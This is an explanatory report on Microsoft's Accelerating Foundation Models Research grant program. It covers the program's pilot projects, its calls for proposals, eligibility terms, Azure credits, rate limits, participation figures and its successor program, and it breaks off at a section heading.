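# Microsoft's Accelerating Foundation Models Research program: calls for proposals, awards and participation

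## What the program was and how it began

Accelerating Foundation Models Research (AFMR) was a Microsoft Research program that gave university researchers credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and access to the AI models that Microsoft hosts there. The program began in April 2023, according to Microsoft's March 2024 feature article *AI ‘for all’*. It started as a small pilot, opened to applicants worldwide that August, and has since ended.

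A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be applied to many tasks. Evelyne Viegas, who worked on the program at Microsoft Research from its start, said in a 2025 podcast episode, Huizinga, Viegas and colleagues' *Ideas*, that Stanford University researchers coined the term because "language model" had become too narrow to cover models that handle images and other kinds of data.

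Azure credits are a prepaid dollar balance that the holder can spend only on Azure. API access lets a researcher's program send text to a model and get text back, with limits on how many requests it can send in a given time. The model stays on the provider's servers, so researchers can study what it does but cannot inspect or change its inner workings.

In early 2023 most academics lacked the machines to run the largest models and had no easy way to use someone else's. Microsoft noted that university researchers often queue for shared computers, which may not be powerful enough to run large models at all. Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models, was invitation-only until May 2022. Microsoft then let businesses apply for a limited preview, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft invites access to Azure OpenAI Service, GPT-3*.

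### The Turing Academic Program

Microsoft had already shared its Turing family of language models with universities on a smaller scale. Microsoft Research's *Turing-NLG* describes an early model with 17 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which the company offered to academics as a demonstration for feedback and research. From 2021, the Microsoft Turing Academic Program let selected teams run experiments on the models. Microsoft offered this access because university teams often lack the data and computing to build and test the largest models, Horvitz and Tiwary explain in *Tapping into Large Language Models with Microsoft’s Turing Academic Program*. Participants could use a text generator with 530 billion parameters, two other Turing models, and Azure computing to run them.

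The two phases were small, reaching twelve institutions in all. The first had six universities and five projects, including a Brown University study of how biased inputs affect a model's output. The second had seven institutions and nine projects, and the Swiss university EPFL took part in both. Some of the work became well known, including Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a broad set of tests for comparing models. The arrangement also served Microsoft, which described it as a private preview in which academics would work closely with company scientists to find harmful behavior, and ways to reduce it, before any general release.

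In the podcast, Viegas said that Microsoft could not scale this effort because serving many groups at once required "more of a programmatic way" of handing out resources and a platform, such as Azure, with security, privacy and confidentiality built in. Microsoft Research was interested in widening access before ChatGPT was released. In autumn 2022, it put the question of how to make its models more accessible to academics on the agenda for a workshop of Turing participants.

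### From ChatGPT to an open call

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Viegas, a specialist in computational linguistics, was excited at first and then worried about "a potential lack of access to this resource outside of industry," as she wrote in Microsoft Research's launch post for the program, *Accelerate Foundation Models Research*. Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, through Azure, which provided the platform that the Turing program had lacked. A team at Microsoft Research then gave a small number of academics access in a pilot.

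Microsoft's feature article dates the program's launch to April 2023, but the program's web page dates from July 21, 2023, according to the page record of Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* (2023). The first open call followed on August 24, and the launch post appeared only after the proposals had been submitted.

The program's name has also varied. It begins with "Accelerate" in the August call, Microsoft Research's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023), with "Advancing" in the feature article of March 2024, and with "Accelerating" on the program's current page. The abbreviation AFMR fits all three. At least one group of grantees used AFMAR, for "Accelerate Foundation Models Academic Research", so a search for AFMR alone may miss some of the program's papers.

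On the program's page, Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, the company set three goals:

- to align AI with shared human goals, values and preferences, through research on the models themselves that makes them safer, more robust and more transparent, and through new ways of evaluating them;
- to improve human interactions with AI through sociotechnical research, which studies people and technology together, with the aim of raising trust, creativity and productivity and narrowing the digital divide;
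- to accelerate discovery in the natural sciences, for example by using models to generate hypotheses and scientific data.

These goals are very broad, and Microsoft set no targets for them. This makes it difficult for an outsider to judge whether the program met them, though one can still consider whether a particular project falls under one of them.

Microsoft also tied the program to federal policy. Viegas said in the feature article that the company designed AFMR partly to support voluntary commitments on safe and trustworthy AI drafted by the Biden administration. The White House announced those commitments on July 21, 2023, the same date that appears on the record of the program's web page. The pilot was about three months old by then, so the commitments are a more plausible motive for the public program than for the pilot. In January 2024, Microsoft Research's *Announcing recipients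 of the AFMR Minority Serving Institutions grant* also linked AFMR to the company's later pledge to support President Biden's executive order on AI.

### The pilot projects

Microsoft's launch post describes four pilot projects. Three of the four groups wrote papers, which do not always agree with the post's descriptions.

The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) teaches most of its courses in English. Alice Oh, a professor of computing there, wanted students to have a chatbot for their writing courses when the semester began in March 2023. *RECIPE* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes what her team built. The platform showed the student's essay on the left and a chat window on the right. The model had hidden instructions to act as a writing teacher, guide the student step by step and not rewrite the essay all at once. The first message the student saw was a request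 to summarize what the class had just covered.

The team deployed the platform for 213 students (91 undergraduates and 122 graduates) and seven instructors. Before each session, students stated what help they expected and how well they understood the topic. During the session, the platform saved the conversation, the student's rating of each reply and the successive versions of the essay. Afterwards, students reported what help they had received, how confident they were in the essay and, if they had changed nothing, why.

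Han, Yoo and colleagues (2024) released the semester's data in *RECIPE4U*, covering 212 students and 1,913 student messages. Students rated about 80 percent of the chatbot's replies 4 or 5 out of 5. They most often asked for help with grammar, vocabulary, spelling and punctuation. Average essay scores rose from 10.08 to 11.17 out of 15 between the first and final drafts. But the students were also taking a writing course during those months, and the team reported no comparison group, so the chatbot's share of the gain is unknown. In *ChEDDAR*, an earlier version of the dataset paper, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported that 60 percent of undergraduates had used the platform to translate text.

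The logs also contain misuse, including 22 cases in which students asked for answers to quizzes and assignments. One student asked the chatbot to write a passage and pasted the result into the essay unchanged, although Microsoft's article says the team designed the chatbot not to write essays. The chatbot also made mistakes, such as advising a comma after a word that was not in the essay.

According to the papers, this chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, though Microsoft twice described it as running on GPT-4, a newer and stronger model. The team used GPT-4 only later, to test whether AI models could label the students' intentions and predict their satisfaction. In the acknowledgments of both 2023 papers, the team thanked only Elice, a Korean education company. In 2024 it also thanked AFMR, for models and Azure credits.

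After a scan, a radiologist dictates detailed findings and then condenses them into a short "impression" that other doctors act on. The Stanford project set out to automate the second step. Microsoft's description of the project's methods closely matches *RadAdapt* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023). The RadAdapt team, however, used small, freely available models of at most 738 million parameters and trained them on its own graphics card. The best results came from a model already trained on clinical text, which the team adapted by adding and training a small set of new parameters, 0.32 percent of the total, and leaving the rest unchanged. Three radiologists scored the output well for coherence, accuracy and coverage of critical information, but the team wanted more testing before any clinical use. The team credited the US National Institutes of Health and did not mention Microsoft.

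Microsoft's credits appear in a follow-up, *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), which compared eight models on radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and doctor-patient conversations. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's parameters, so the team had to use it through an API and could not retrain it on its own hardware as it did the open models. The team could only put worked examples into the prompt. GPT-4 still performed best when given as many examples as would fit.

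Ten physicians then compared GPT-4's summaries with those of medical experts on every task except the conversations, without knowing which was which. They rated the two equal in 45 percent of cases, preferred GPT-4 in 36 percent and preferred the expert in 19 percent. GPT-4 invented information in 5 percent of samples, and the experts did in 12 percent. On radiology reports, the subject of the pilot project, the physicians did not find GPT-4 more concise. The team also warned that they could not check whether GPT-4's training data included the test data. This is the strongest scientific result connected with the pilot, but AFMR was not its only source of support. The team thanked Microsoft for Azure OpenAI credits from both the program and a separate cloud grant to Stanford.

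Researchers at North Carolina A&T State University planned to use drone video to adapt foundation models for estimating traffic conditions. They would combine these models with physics-informed neural networks, which build known physical laws into what the network learns. By March 2024, GPT-4 had a more modest role, letting city planners or residents ask the system questions in ordinary language, such as how fast vehicles were moving at a given spot, while other models analyzed the traffic. The system was still in development, and neither Microsoft account includes any measure of how well it worked.

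**Astronomy at Harvard and the Australian National University.** Astronomers at the two universities used GPT-4 to query the research literature. In *Galactic ChitChat* (2023), they found that it answered expert questions markedly better when they also supplied relevant papers. In *Harnessing the Power of Adversarial Prompting and Large Language Models* (2023), they had it propose hypotheses from sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 papers. One copy of GPT-4 proposed an idea, a second criticized it, and a third reworked the criticism and passed it back to the first. Adding more papers improved the ideas only when combined with these rounds of criticism.

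By March 2024 the group had a chat application that drew on more than 300,000 papers, and it hoped to build smaller astronomy models because GPT-4 needs so much computing. In its first paper, from April 2023, the month of Microsoft's launch, the group thanked OpenAI for access to GPT-4, so at least some of this work did not depend on the pilot.

### Gaps in the pilot's record

Microsoft has published very little about the pilot. The launch post says it had "a small number of participants" and gives the four projects as examples, so there may have been others. The post does not explain how Microsoft found or chose the participants, how much credit each received, how long access lasted or what limits applied. The pilot's subject matter is also uncertain. The podcast's host said that it "revolved around health applications", but only one of the four projects fits that description.

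In the same post, Microsoft called the pilot a success and said that success had inspired the larger program, but noted that the research was still underway. It did not say what it had measured. The KAIST and Stanford teams thanked Microsoft for credits in their papers without stating the credits' value, so the papers do not show what the pilot cost either.

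## How proposals were invited and chosen

### The open call of fall 2023

The open call ran for 19 days, from August 24, 2023, until midnight Pacific time on September 12. Microsoft Research planned to notify applicants 10 days later, on September 22, and to begin setting up the successful ones immediately. The research period was due to end in January 2024.

A window this short favors people who hear about a call immediately and already have an idea. It also fell when many universities were starting a new academic year. Some research offices passed the news on quickly. Advanced Research Computing at the University of British Columbia posted *Microsoft accepting proposals for Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023) on August 25, the day after the call opened. A researcher whose university had no office watching for such calls could easily have lost a week or missed the deadline.

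According to Microsoft's *How to apply* (2023), a proposal needed only the lead researcher's name and university, a title, and a summary of one or two pages. The summary had to cover the project's goals, scope, use of resources, expected outcomes and potential impact. Microsoft did not ask for a budget, a list of publications or letters of support.

The quick decision also suited a field in which AI models were changing month by month. An applicant could go from reading the call to having an answer in 29 days, while many public funders take several months. But Microsoft Research received close to 400 proposals, so its reviewers had to review about 40 a day, including weekends. The proposals were short enough to make that manageable, but the reviewers would have had little time to consult outside experts.

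The four-month research period suited projects that could start prompting a model right away, but was much harder for teams that first had to hire a student, obtain ethics approval or collect data.

Microsoft suggested 13 research questions, which it described as potential topics. It grouped them under the program's three goals, which Boston University's *Call for Proposals* (2023) words a little differently from the program's own page:

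- **Align AI systems with human goals and preferences.** How should researchers evaluate foundation models? How can they reduce bias, manipulation and misinformation, let models keep learning from human feedback, and keep outputs faithful to real-world evidence and experimental findings?
- **Advance beneficial applications of AI.** What are the social and environmental impacts of these models, and how do they affect people's behavior, thinking and emotions? How can developers make AI inclusive, how can people use it responsibly and transparently, and how might it help creative work?
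- **Accelerate scientific discovery in the natural and life sciences.** How might models speed up the generation of hypotheses and the interpretation of data? Which new datasets do scientists need, and how can models make existing data easier to find and reuse?

These questions gave people outside computer science a clear way to contribute. Cesar Torres, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Arlington who studies creative work and later won a grant, told Huizinga and colleagues that it was "really refreshing" to see a call that considered the human side of the technology.

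### Who could apply, and on what conditions

The principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, had to be a full-time faculty member at a degree-granting college or university. Students and postdoctoral researchers could take part only under a professor. The rule also excluded independent researchers and most nonprofit groups, some of which do prominent work on AI safety and evaluation.

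Microsoft may have made exceptions. Microsoft Research lists Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the Santa Fe Institute, a research center, among its collaborators. But researchers there could also have held faculty posts elsewhere.

Proposals had to be in English, and the work had to be academic and non-commercial. Projects were also limited to the uses that Microsoft already approved for Azure OpenAI Service, a commercial product, and participants had to accept the service's code of conduct.

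Microsoft accepted no duty to keep proposals confidential and told applicants to leave out anything proprietary or sensitive. Applicants also agreed that it could use their names, likenesses and proposal content in publicity. These terms suited researchers who share ideas early better than those with an unpublished method or a possible patent, who would have had to describe their projects vaguely or not apply.

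### The call for Minority Serving Institutions

Minority Serving Institutions (MSIs) are US colleges and universities that serve many students from minority groups. Microsoft's second call focused on historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), which were founded before 1964 to educate Black Americans, and on Hispanic-serving institutions (HSIs), where at least a quarter of undergraduates are Hispanic.

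Viegas said in the Huizinga and colleagues podcast that Microsoft had begun "in a naive way." The global call drew a large response but "really no participation from MSIs" at the beginning. Viegas thought that Microsoft had concentrated on the technology and that people already in its network had responded, while many others did not know about the call or did not think they could apply. Viegas added that professors at some of these institutions have very heavy teaching loads, so access to models would be of little use unless someone had time to work with them. The new call therefore offered Azure credits and money to support students.

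This explanation is plausible, but Microsoft has not published a survey of people who did not apply or a breakdown of applicants by institution. The 19-day window at the start of term may also have contributed, since it is hardest on people who teach the most. Microsoft already had contacts at an HBCU, North Carolina A&T State University, which had taken part in the pilot.

Microsoft's *Innovation + Society* (2024), a set of slides from April 2024, gives the terms of the second call. Applicants again wrote two pages, including an abstract, and chose among the same three goals. This time, Microsoft also held a question session on November 15, 2023, before the November 30 deadline. Such a session helps applicants who know no one at the company ask what it wants. The slides do not give an opening date, so it is unclear whether applicants had more time to write. The research period ran from January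 to June 2024, longer than the open call's, and Microsoft planned to bring participants to its headquarters afterwards to present their work and meet people.

Microsoft Research announced ten recipients on January 30, 2024. They came from eight institutions, of which three are HBCUs and five are HSIs.

| Institution | Type | Recipients and projects |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama A&M University | HBCU | Xiang (Susie) Zhao: environmental justice in disaster recovery and city planning |
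| Morehouse College | HBCU | Kinnis Gosha: testing hybrid AI systems that evaluate workers' performance |
| Morehouse School of Medicine | HBCU | Muhammed Idris: communication about cancer that fits patients' cultures |
| San Diego State University | HSI | Hajar Homayouni: synthetic medical data that protect privacy |
| University of California, Riverside | HSI | Amr Magdy: visual models for cameras that analyze their own images |
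| University of Illinois Chicago | HSI | Nikita Soni: visual storytelling tools for children; Pedram Rooshenas: a teaching assistant for computer science courses |
| University of Texas at Arlington | HSI | Cesar Torres: decisions in creative work; Junzhou Huang: predicting survival from pathology images and text |
| University of Texas at El Paso | HSI | Davi Valerio de Queiroz Rodrigues: connecting language models with wireless sensing |

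Seven of the ten grants went to Hispanic-serving institutions, all of them large public universities. The targeted call brought in institutions that Microsoft wanted to reach, but it did less for small colleges where professors spend most of their time teaching. The program lists none of the ten projects under scientific discovery, although that was one of the call's three goals.

Two of the recipients described their work in the podcast. One of them, Torres, runs a workshop where people practice crafts such as ceramics and glassmaking, and studies "functional fixation," the habit of seeing only a tool's usual purpose. Torres's group uses language models to suggest other uses for the tools and materials at hand. Torres said that at a research weekend for undergraduates, people and AI together did better than either alone, but gave no figures.

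Idris studies information about breast and cervical cancer screening because Black and Hispanic women in the United States have lower screening rates and later diagnoses. The team compared general-purpose models with models trained on medical or scientific text. The general models wrote information that was easier to understand but less safe and less accurate. A health chatbot built on a general model could therefore expose the patients who most need plain language to more errors.

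Three more HBCUs joined AFMR outside these ten grants: Fisk University, Prairie View A&M University and Savannah State University. Microsoft Research lists them as collaborators but does not say when or how they joined, so the list can't be used to check Viegas's account of the first call. Microsoft called the ten recipients "inaugural," which suggests that it had further rounds in mind, but the program's main page lists none.

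### The call announced for 2024

After the fall call, Microsoft Research said it expected to ask for more proposals "throughout the coming year." Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published in May, named four themes for the next call:

- AI cognition and the economy
- AI for creativity
- evaluation and measurement
- AI data engagement for the natural and life sciences.

The 2023 questions had already covered evaluation, creativity and scientific data, so the main new topic was the economy. The report gave no opening date, deadline or award terms.

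It is unclear whether this call ever took place. No call page, deadline or list of winners for the four themes appears to be public. The program's main page, which Microsoft last edited in December 2025, does not link to a page for this call, but it does not link to the 2023 call either, so the missing link is weak evidence that the call never took place. Microsoft could have invited proposals privately, moved the themes into other programs or dropped the plan.

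The closest match to the future call promised in the report is a Microsoft research network on how generative AI affects thinking, work and economic growth. The network's web page, Microsoft's *AI, Cognition, and the Economy (AICE)* (2024), dates from January 25, about four months before the report. Microsoft's *AICE Accelerator Pilot collaborations* lists 11 projects and labels six of them as AFMR collaborations. One of the six, at the University of Pretoria, aims to adapt models to African users who speak English as a second language. Another, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), treats jobs as chains of tasks to estimate how automation will affect the wider economy.

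Every project on the list has at least one named Microsoft partner. Neither page describes an open competition or explains how Microsoft found the researchers. Microsoft has edited the network's page since January 2024, so it may have added some projects later. These collaborations show that AFMR supported work on the first theme, but not that Microsoft ran the promised call.

That spring, Microsoft's open call *AI and the New Future of Work CFP* (2024) invited proposals from around the world on a related subject, the use of language models in productivity. It had its own name and a narrower subject than the four themes, so it does not fill the gap.

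### What is known about selection

Microsoft disclosed very little about how it judged AFMR proposals. It told applicants to the fall call that it would review proposals internally, accept them at its sole discretion and give no feedback, though staff might contact applicants for clarification. It did not name the reviewers, say how many people read each proposal or publish scoring criteria. The available terms for the MSI call do not cover these points either.

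Because the summary had to cover expected outcomes and potential impact, applicants could reasonably guess that reviewers cared about both. They could not know how much weight each carried, or whether Microsoft also tried to balance countries, disciplines or types of university. Without feedback, rejected applicants could not tell whether their idea was weak or just outside what Microsoft wanted.

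Microsoft has been more open in another call for academic proposals, which listed four criteria: the importance of the research question, the potential impact, the planned method and the qualifications of the principal investigators. Publishing a similar list for AFMR would have taken almost no effort and helped first-time applicants most.

Microsoft evidently read its goals broadly and did not require projects to center on OpenAI's models. Its *AFMR Goal* page on scientific discovery describes 18 projects. A group at University College London proposed BrainGPT, a tool that would find patterns and anomalies in the neuroscience literature. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, planned to train their own model, Frame2seq, to design proteins. A Carnegie Mellon project combined physical models with machine learning to detect and diagnose faults in systems in operation, such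 as industrial ones.

However, the page does not separate the projects by round. It includes Harvard's astronomy work, which began in the pilot, and a University of Texas at Arlington chemistry project that is not among the ten MSI grants. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which projects the reviewers picked in September 2023 or compare them with the rejected proposals.

### AARI and the move to paired projects

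In December 2025, Microsoft introduced a successor to AFMR, Agentic AI Research and Innovation (AARI). The record for Microsoft's page *Agentic AI Research and Innovation* (2025) is dated December 4. Agentic AI systems plan and carry out tasks over several steps. AARI aims to develop valuable applications, understand how agents work, and make them safe and responsible.

Microsoft lists twelve projects, each led by one university researcher and one Microsoft researcher. Several concern safety. Diyi Yang at Stanford and Xing Xie at Microsoft are studying the risks that arise when AI agents work together. Somak Aditya at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur and Amit Sharma at Microsoft are working on ways to check a model's reasoning. A project based in Valencia aims to give early warning when an agent is likely to fail. Others cover robots, supply chains, visual memory and agents that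 adapt to different cultures.

Microsoft has not said how it selected these projects. Its page about them has no deadline, eligibility rules, criteria or invitation to apply. Microsoft does file the page under challenges and describe the projects as part of "Grand Challenges" with academics, which could suggest a competition. It may have run a call elsewhere, approached people it knew or let its own researchers nominate partners.

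The list of universities is consistent with recruitment through existing contacts. Ten of the twelve are also AFMR collaborators; the exceptions are Columbia University and the Technical University of Munich. This overlap is only suggestive, because AFMR's list of collaborators is long and includes many universities that any AI program would be likely to pick. Eight of the twelve are in the United States, and the others are in Germany, India, Singapore and Spain. None of the twelve is an HBCU or one of the eight institutions that received MSI grants.

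Under AFMR's open call in 2023, a professor with no connection to Microsoft could send in a two-page proposal and, if successful, use the company's models without a partner there. Microsoft could support many such projects because each needed little staff time. AARI instead pairs every project with a Microsoft researcher. This limits the number of projects to what the company's staff can take on and probably favors academics they already know, but it gives those academics a colleague who knows the company's systems and has a stake in the results. In this respect AARI is closer to the earlier Turing Academic Program, in which a few chosen teams worked with company scientists, than to the open call that made AFMR much larger.

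AFMR's main page now directs readers to AARI. For anyone interested in collaborating, Microsoft Research provides an email address but no call for proposals.

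## What grantees received

### The fall 2023 award

Microsoft offered successful applicants to the fall 2023 call up to $20,000 in Azure credits, which they could use until January 31, 2024. The call from Microsoft Research listed what they might get access to:

- OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which researchers could prompt or fine-tune (train further on their own examples)
- GPT-4, for prompting only
- Codex, a set of models that read and write computer code
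- embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can find other texts with similar meanings
- DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions
- open models, including Meta's Llama 2 family
- Azure's speech, vision, translation and decision services
- Microsoft's free software tools for working with foundation models.

Microsoft promised little of this, saying that the resources "may be made available" and that access to OpenAI's models "may include" those on the list. Applicants could not tell whether a project would get $20,000 or $2,000, or whether one that depended on GPT-4 would get access to it.

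At least one grantee outside the ten MSI awards got the full amount. UIC's *Mohan Zalake receives support from Microsoft Accelerating Foundation Model Research (AFMR) initiative* reports $20,000 in credits and access to models for a study of AI "digital twins" of doctors, but mentions no cash. Microsoft has not published the sizes of the other awards.

Access to GPT-4 was valuable apart from the credits, because in mid-2023 Microsoft still offered the model to Azure customers only on request, and a professor with $20,000 to spend could not count on being able to buy it. Meta let researchers download Llama 2, so for that model the credits mainly saved them from having to find a machine to run it on. Researchers could also examine Llama 2's inner workings, which they could not do with GPT-4.

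### Cash for Minority Serving Institutions

The second call offered the same amount of credit and added cash, according to the slides from Microsoft.

| | Fall 2023 open call | MSI call |
|---|---|---|
| Azure credits | Up to $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cash | None listed | $50,000, unrestricted |
| Research period | September 2023 to January 2024 | January to June 2024 |
| Visit to Microsoft | None listed | Presentations and networking in Redmond, Washington |

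The cash was worth two and a half times the credits. Because it was unrestricted, a professor could use it to pay students, buy equipment or travel. Paying students was especially important for professors with heavy teaching loads, which Viegas described to Huizinga and colleagues.

Alabama A&M University's *Zhao Will Use $50,000 Grant for Collaborative AI Research* (2024) confirms the cash award for one recipient. In the version published by NNPA, a US association of Black-owned newspapers, Xiang (Susie) Zhao said faculty and students would learn to use Microsoft's tools.

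If all ten recipients received the full award, the cash awards totaled $500,000, a small sum for Microsoft. The reasoning behind them applies well beyond HBCUs and HSIs, since many professors elsewhere in the world also teach heavy loads, but the open call listed no money for their students.

### Contact with Microsoft and newer models

Viegas said the program gave grantees access to people as well as to computing. For example, the MSI group visited Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters. Muhammed Idris of Morehouse School of Medicine said that spending time there and meeting other grantees made him appreciate how important it is to think about how people will use a technology in the real world.

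Viegas said Microsoft also learned from the visit about needs "beyond the infrastructure" and then tried to apply those lessons across AFMR. But the fall 2023 call did not promise grantees a Microsoft mentor or a visit. Viegas also called the time zones in international collaborations "a nightmare," so distant grantees may have found it harder to get help.

By the 2025 podcast, grantees could also use Phi, Microsoft's family of smaller language models. This suggests that some grantees had access well after January 2024, though Microsoft has not published the terms of any later awards or extensions.

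### How far $20,000 went

Azure charges for language models by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. In English, 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words. The standard version of GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output from April 2023, according to Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service*.

Suppose a researcher sends GPT-4 a 1,000-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer. The prompt costs $0.03 and the answer costs another $0.03, for a total of $0.06. Dividing $20,000 by $0.06 gives about 333,000 requests. The same calculation for two other models available in 2023 shows how much the choice of model mattered:

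| Model | Cost of one request | Requests for $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard version | $0.06 | about 333,000 |
| GPT-4, version for longer texts | $0.12 | about 167,000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.0025 | 8 million |

The maximum award was plenty for many projects. Students in the KAIST pilot sent 1,913 messages in a semester, which would have cost about $115 at the GPT-4 rate. A real chatbot would cost more because it resends the earlier conversation with each new message. A team testing GPT-4 on 10,000 questions would pay $600 per run and could afford 33 runs. But labeling a million documents with GPT-4 would cost $60,000, three times the maximum award.

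These figures apply only if the researcher got the full $20,000 and spent it on nothing else. Storage, rented machines and other Azure services would have drawn on the same balance.

### Rate limits

Azure limits the number of tokens a customer can process each minute, so a grantee with plenty of credit could still have to wait. Each Azure subscription gets a default quota for most models, set separately for each region and model, according to an answer in Mohammad's forum thread *Azure OpenAI quota increase request* (2023).

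The customer divides that quota among deployments, which are copies of a model set up for a particular use. In an example from Microsoft, a customer with 240,000 tokens per minute for GPT-3.5 Turbo in one region could give them all to one deployment or split them between two. Each 1,000 tokens of quota also allows six requests per minute.

When a program exceeds the limit, Azure rejects its new requests with error code 429 until the next measuring period, which may be only a second long. Microsoft gives the example of a deployment limited to 600 requests per minute. If Azure checks every second, it rejects the eleventh request in any second, even if the program is idle for the rest of the minute. Researchers therefore have to write programs that spread out their requests and retry the ones that fail.

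Microsoft was short of capacity when it launched the call. In tlcs's *Azure OpenAI Quota increase* (2023), a customer building a chatbot complained that too small a quota had stopped their work. A Microsoft moderator replied on August 9 that the company had paused quota increases for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and could not say when they would resume. A moderator gave a similar answer in Gosden's *How to increase token limit for OpenAI models* (2023) on September 7, five days before the proposal deadline.

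Microsoft overwrites its list of limits when they change, so the exact defaults for fall 2023 are hard to establish. A version of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service quotas and limits* from the first half of 2024 lists a limit of 20,000 to 40,000 tokens per minute for GPT-4, depending on the region. It lists a quota for standard GPT-4 in only five regions, none in the United States. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, had a limit of 80,000 to 150,000, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 240,000 to 300,000.

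At 20,000 tokens per minute, a researcher could make 13 of the example requests each minute. A script running at that rate day and night would use up $20,000 in credits in about 17 days, so the limit would not have stopped most researchers from spending their credits on experiments that could run in the background. It would have been a bigger problem for live uses. If 30 students in a class all sent a question in the same minute, Azure would have rejected many of the questions.

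Limits rose quickly for newer models. By late 2024, Microsoft gave ordinary customers 450,000 tokens per minute for GPT-4o on its global service, and large customers with enterprise agreements 30 million. By mid-2025, the default for GPT-4.1 was 1 million, according to Microsoft. But in late 2024, student accounts and free trials had only 1,000 tokens per minute, too few for even one of the example requests.

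Microsoft has not published a rate limit specific to AFMR. It also has not said what type of account grantees used or whether it raised their quotas. The call for a similar program should state the limit, since applicants who plan to offer a chatbot to patients or students need to know it as much as the dollar amount.

### What credits could not buy

Grantees could not use Azure credits to pay student stipends, programmers' salaries or volunteers' fees. For example, the credits would not have paid the ten physicians who judged GPT-4's summaries in the Stanford study. Grantees needed other funding to pay people, and some of their papers show where it came from.

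*Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (2024), a paper on how well models plan tasks with steps that can overlap, acknowledges Azure credits from AFMR to one of its authors. Cohere For AI gave computing credits to another author. Studentships, the Alan Turing Institute and two British research councils funded the researchers themselves.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) had support from an AFMR grant, a scholarship funded by Open Philanthropy, and Spanish and European public grants. OpenAI also provided research access to several models. The AFMR credits supplemented this other support, without which a professor would have found them harder to turn into a paper.

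The expiry date made this worse. Microsoft planned to notify applicants on September 22, 2023, 131 days before the credits expired. A team that planned to spend $20,000 evenly over that period but could not start until December 1 would, at its planned pace, have spent less than half of the money by the deadline. It could have run more experiments each day to catch up, but only within its rate limit, and it would have had less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

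Credits could also expire while a paper was under review. Journals and conferences often take months to review a paper, and reviewers may ask for another experiment. A team that finished its main work in January 2024 would probably have needed another way to pay for that experiment. Letting credits last a year would have helped with both problems without raising the maximum award.

### Setting up Azure

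Azure is built for businesses, and a newcomer has to create an account, choose a region, deploy a model and divide up a quota before sending a first prompt. Cesar Torres of the University of Texas at Arlington set it up for a class. "It took time, it took effort," Torres said in the podcast, "but the payoff has been incredible." Students from the class later shared what they had learned with their peers. Torres also admitted having undervalued infrastructure and the time spent on groundwork that others can build on.

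Viegas acknowledged "the pain and gain" of using an industrial system. One benefit for Idris was having other services on the same platform. Idris's team used Azure's speech-to-text service to make its cancer information more accessible, and was trying to use image models to make visual aids for people who struggle with written health information.

These accounts are useful, but they come from a Microsoft podcast, which is unlikely to feature the least satisfied grantees. Both guests also had MSI grants, which included $50,000 in cash that could help pay for time spent learning Azure. Microsoft has published no survey of how long grantees needed to get started or how many let their credits expire.

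### A larger award from the same company

Microsoft committed $20 million in Azure credits to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a program led by the US National Science Foundation that provides researchers with computing, data and models. That would have funded 1,000 AFMR awards at the fall 2023 maximum. Microsoft had made 38 grants from the commitment by the time of its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Split equally, the full sum would come to about $526,000 per grant, although Microsoft may well have kept some for later grants.

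The total value of AFMR's credits is unknown. Microsoft counted 200 projects in March 2024. If each had received $20,000, the credits would have come to $4 million, a fifth of the NAIRR commitment. Both totals value the credits at Azure's prices, so the cost to Microsoft was probably lower.

Microsoft's larger grants, for NAIRR researchers, offered powerful Nvidia chips as well as access to models. The hardware included linked machines for training large models, which Microsoft preferred to give to projects that could start immediately and keep them in full use. Scientists new to machine learning could also apply to work with Microsoft's researchers and engineers.

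NAIRR projects also had more time. Washington University told its researchers that the pilot reviewed proposals every month and made awards for 12 months, which is about three times as long as AFMR grantees had in the fall 2023 round. But the pilot served researchers in the United States, while AFMR, the smaller program, had a global open call.

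## How many took part, and where

AFMR supported more than 123 institutions in 19 countries, according to Microsoft's latest count, from 2025. The company's earlier figures are easy to misread because each measures something different.

| Published | Microsoft's figures | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | Close to 400 proposals, 170 universities, 33 countries | Applications to the open call |
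| March 2024 | 200 projects, 15 countries | Projects in the grant program |
| May 2024 | 212 principal investigators, 117 institutions, 17 countries | Researchers with access to Azure OpenAI Service through AFMR |
| 2025 | Over 300 papers, over 123 institutions, 19 countries | Publications, and institutions the program supported |

The fall 2023 figures come from Microsoft Research's launch post, and the March 2024 figures come from Microsoft's feature article. The last two rows come from the yearly responsible AI reports that Microsoft began publishing in 2024.

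The 2025 figures are the hardest to interpret. Microsoft wrote that AFMR researchers had published over 300 papers "supporting over 123 institutions in 19 countries." These institutions could be the ones that received grants or the ones where the papers' authors worked. They are more likely the grant recipients, because the program's page lists almost exactly that many collaborators.

Microsoft does not seem to have published a newer count. Its 2024 annual report, quoted on Microsoft's *News & features* page, mentions only grants to "hundreds of projects." The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, which Microsoft published in September 2026, mentions AFMR only as the program that its successor, AARI, built on when describing Microsoft's support for outside research.

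### Which comparisons hold

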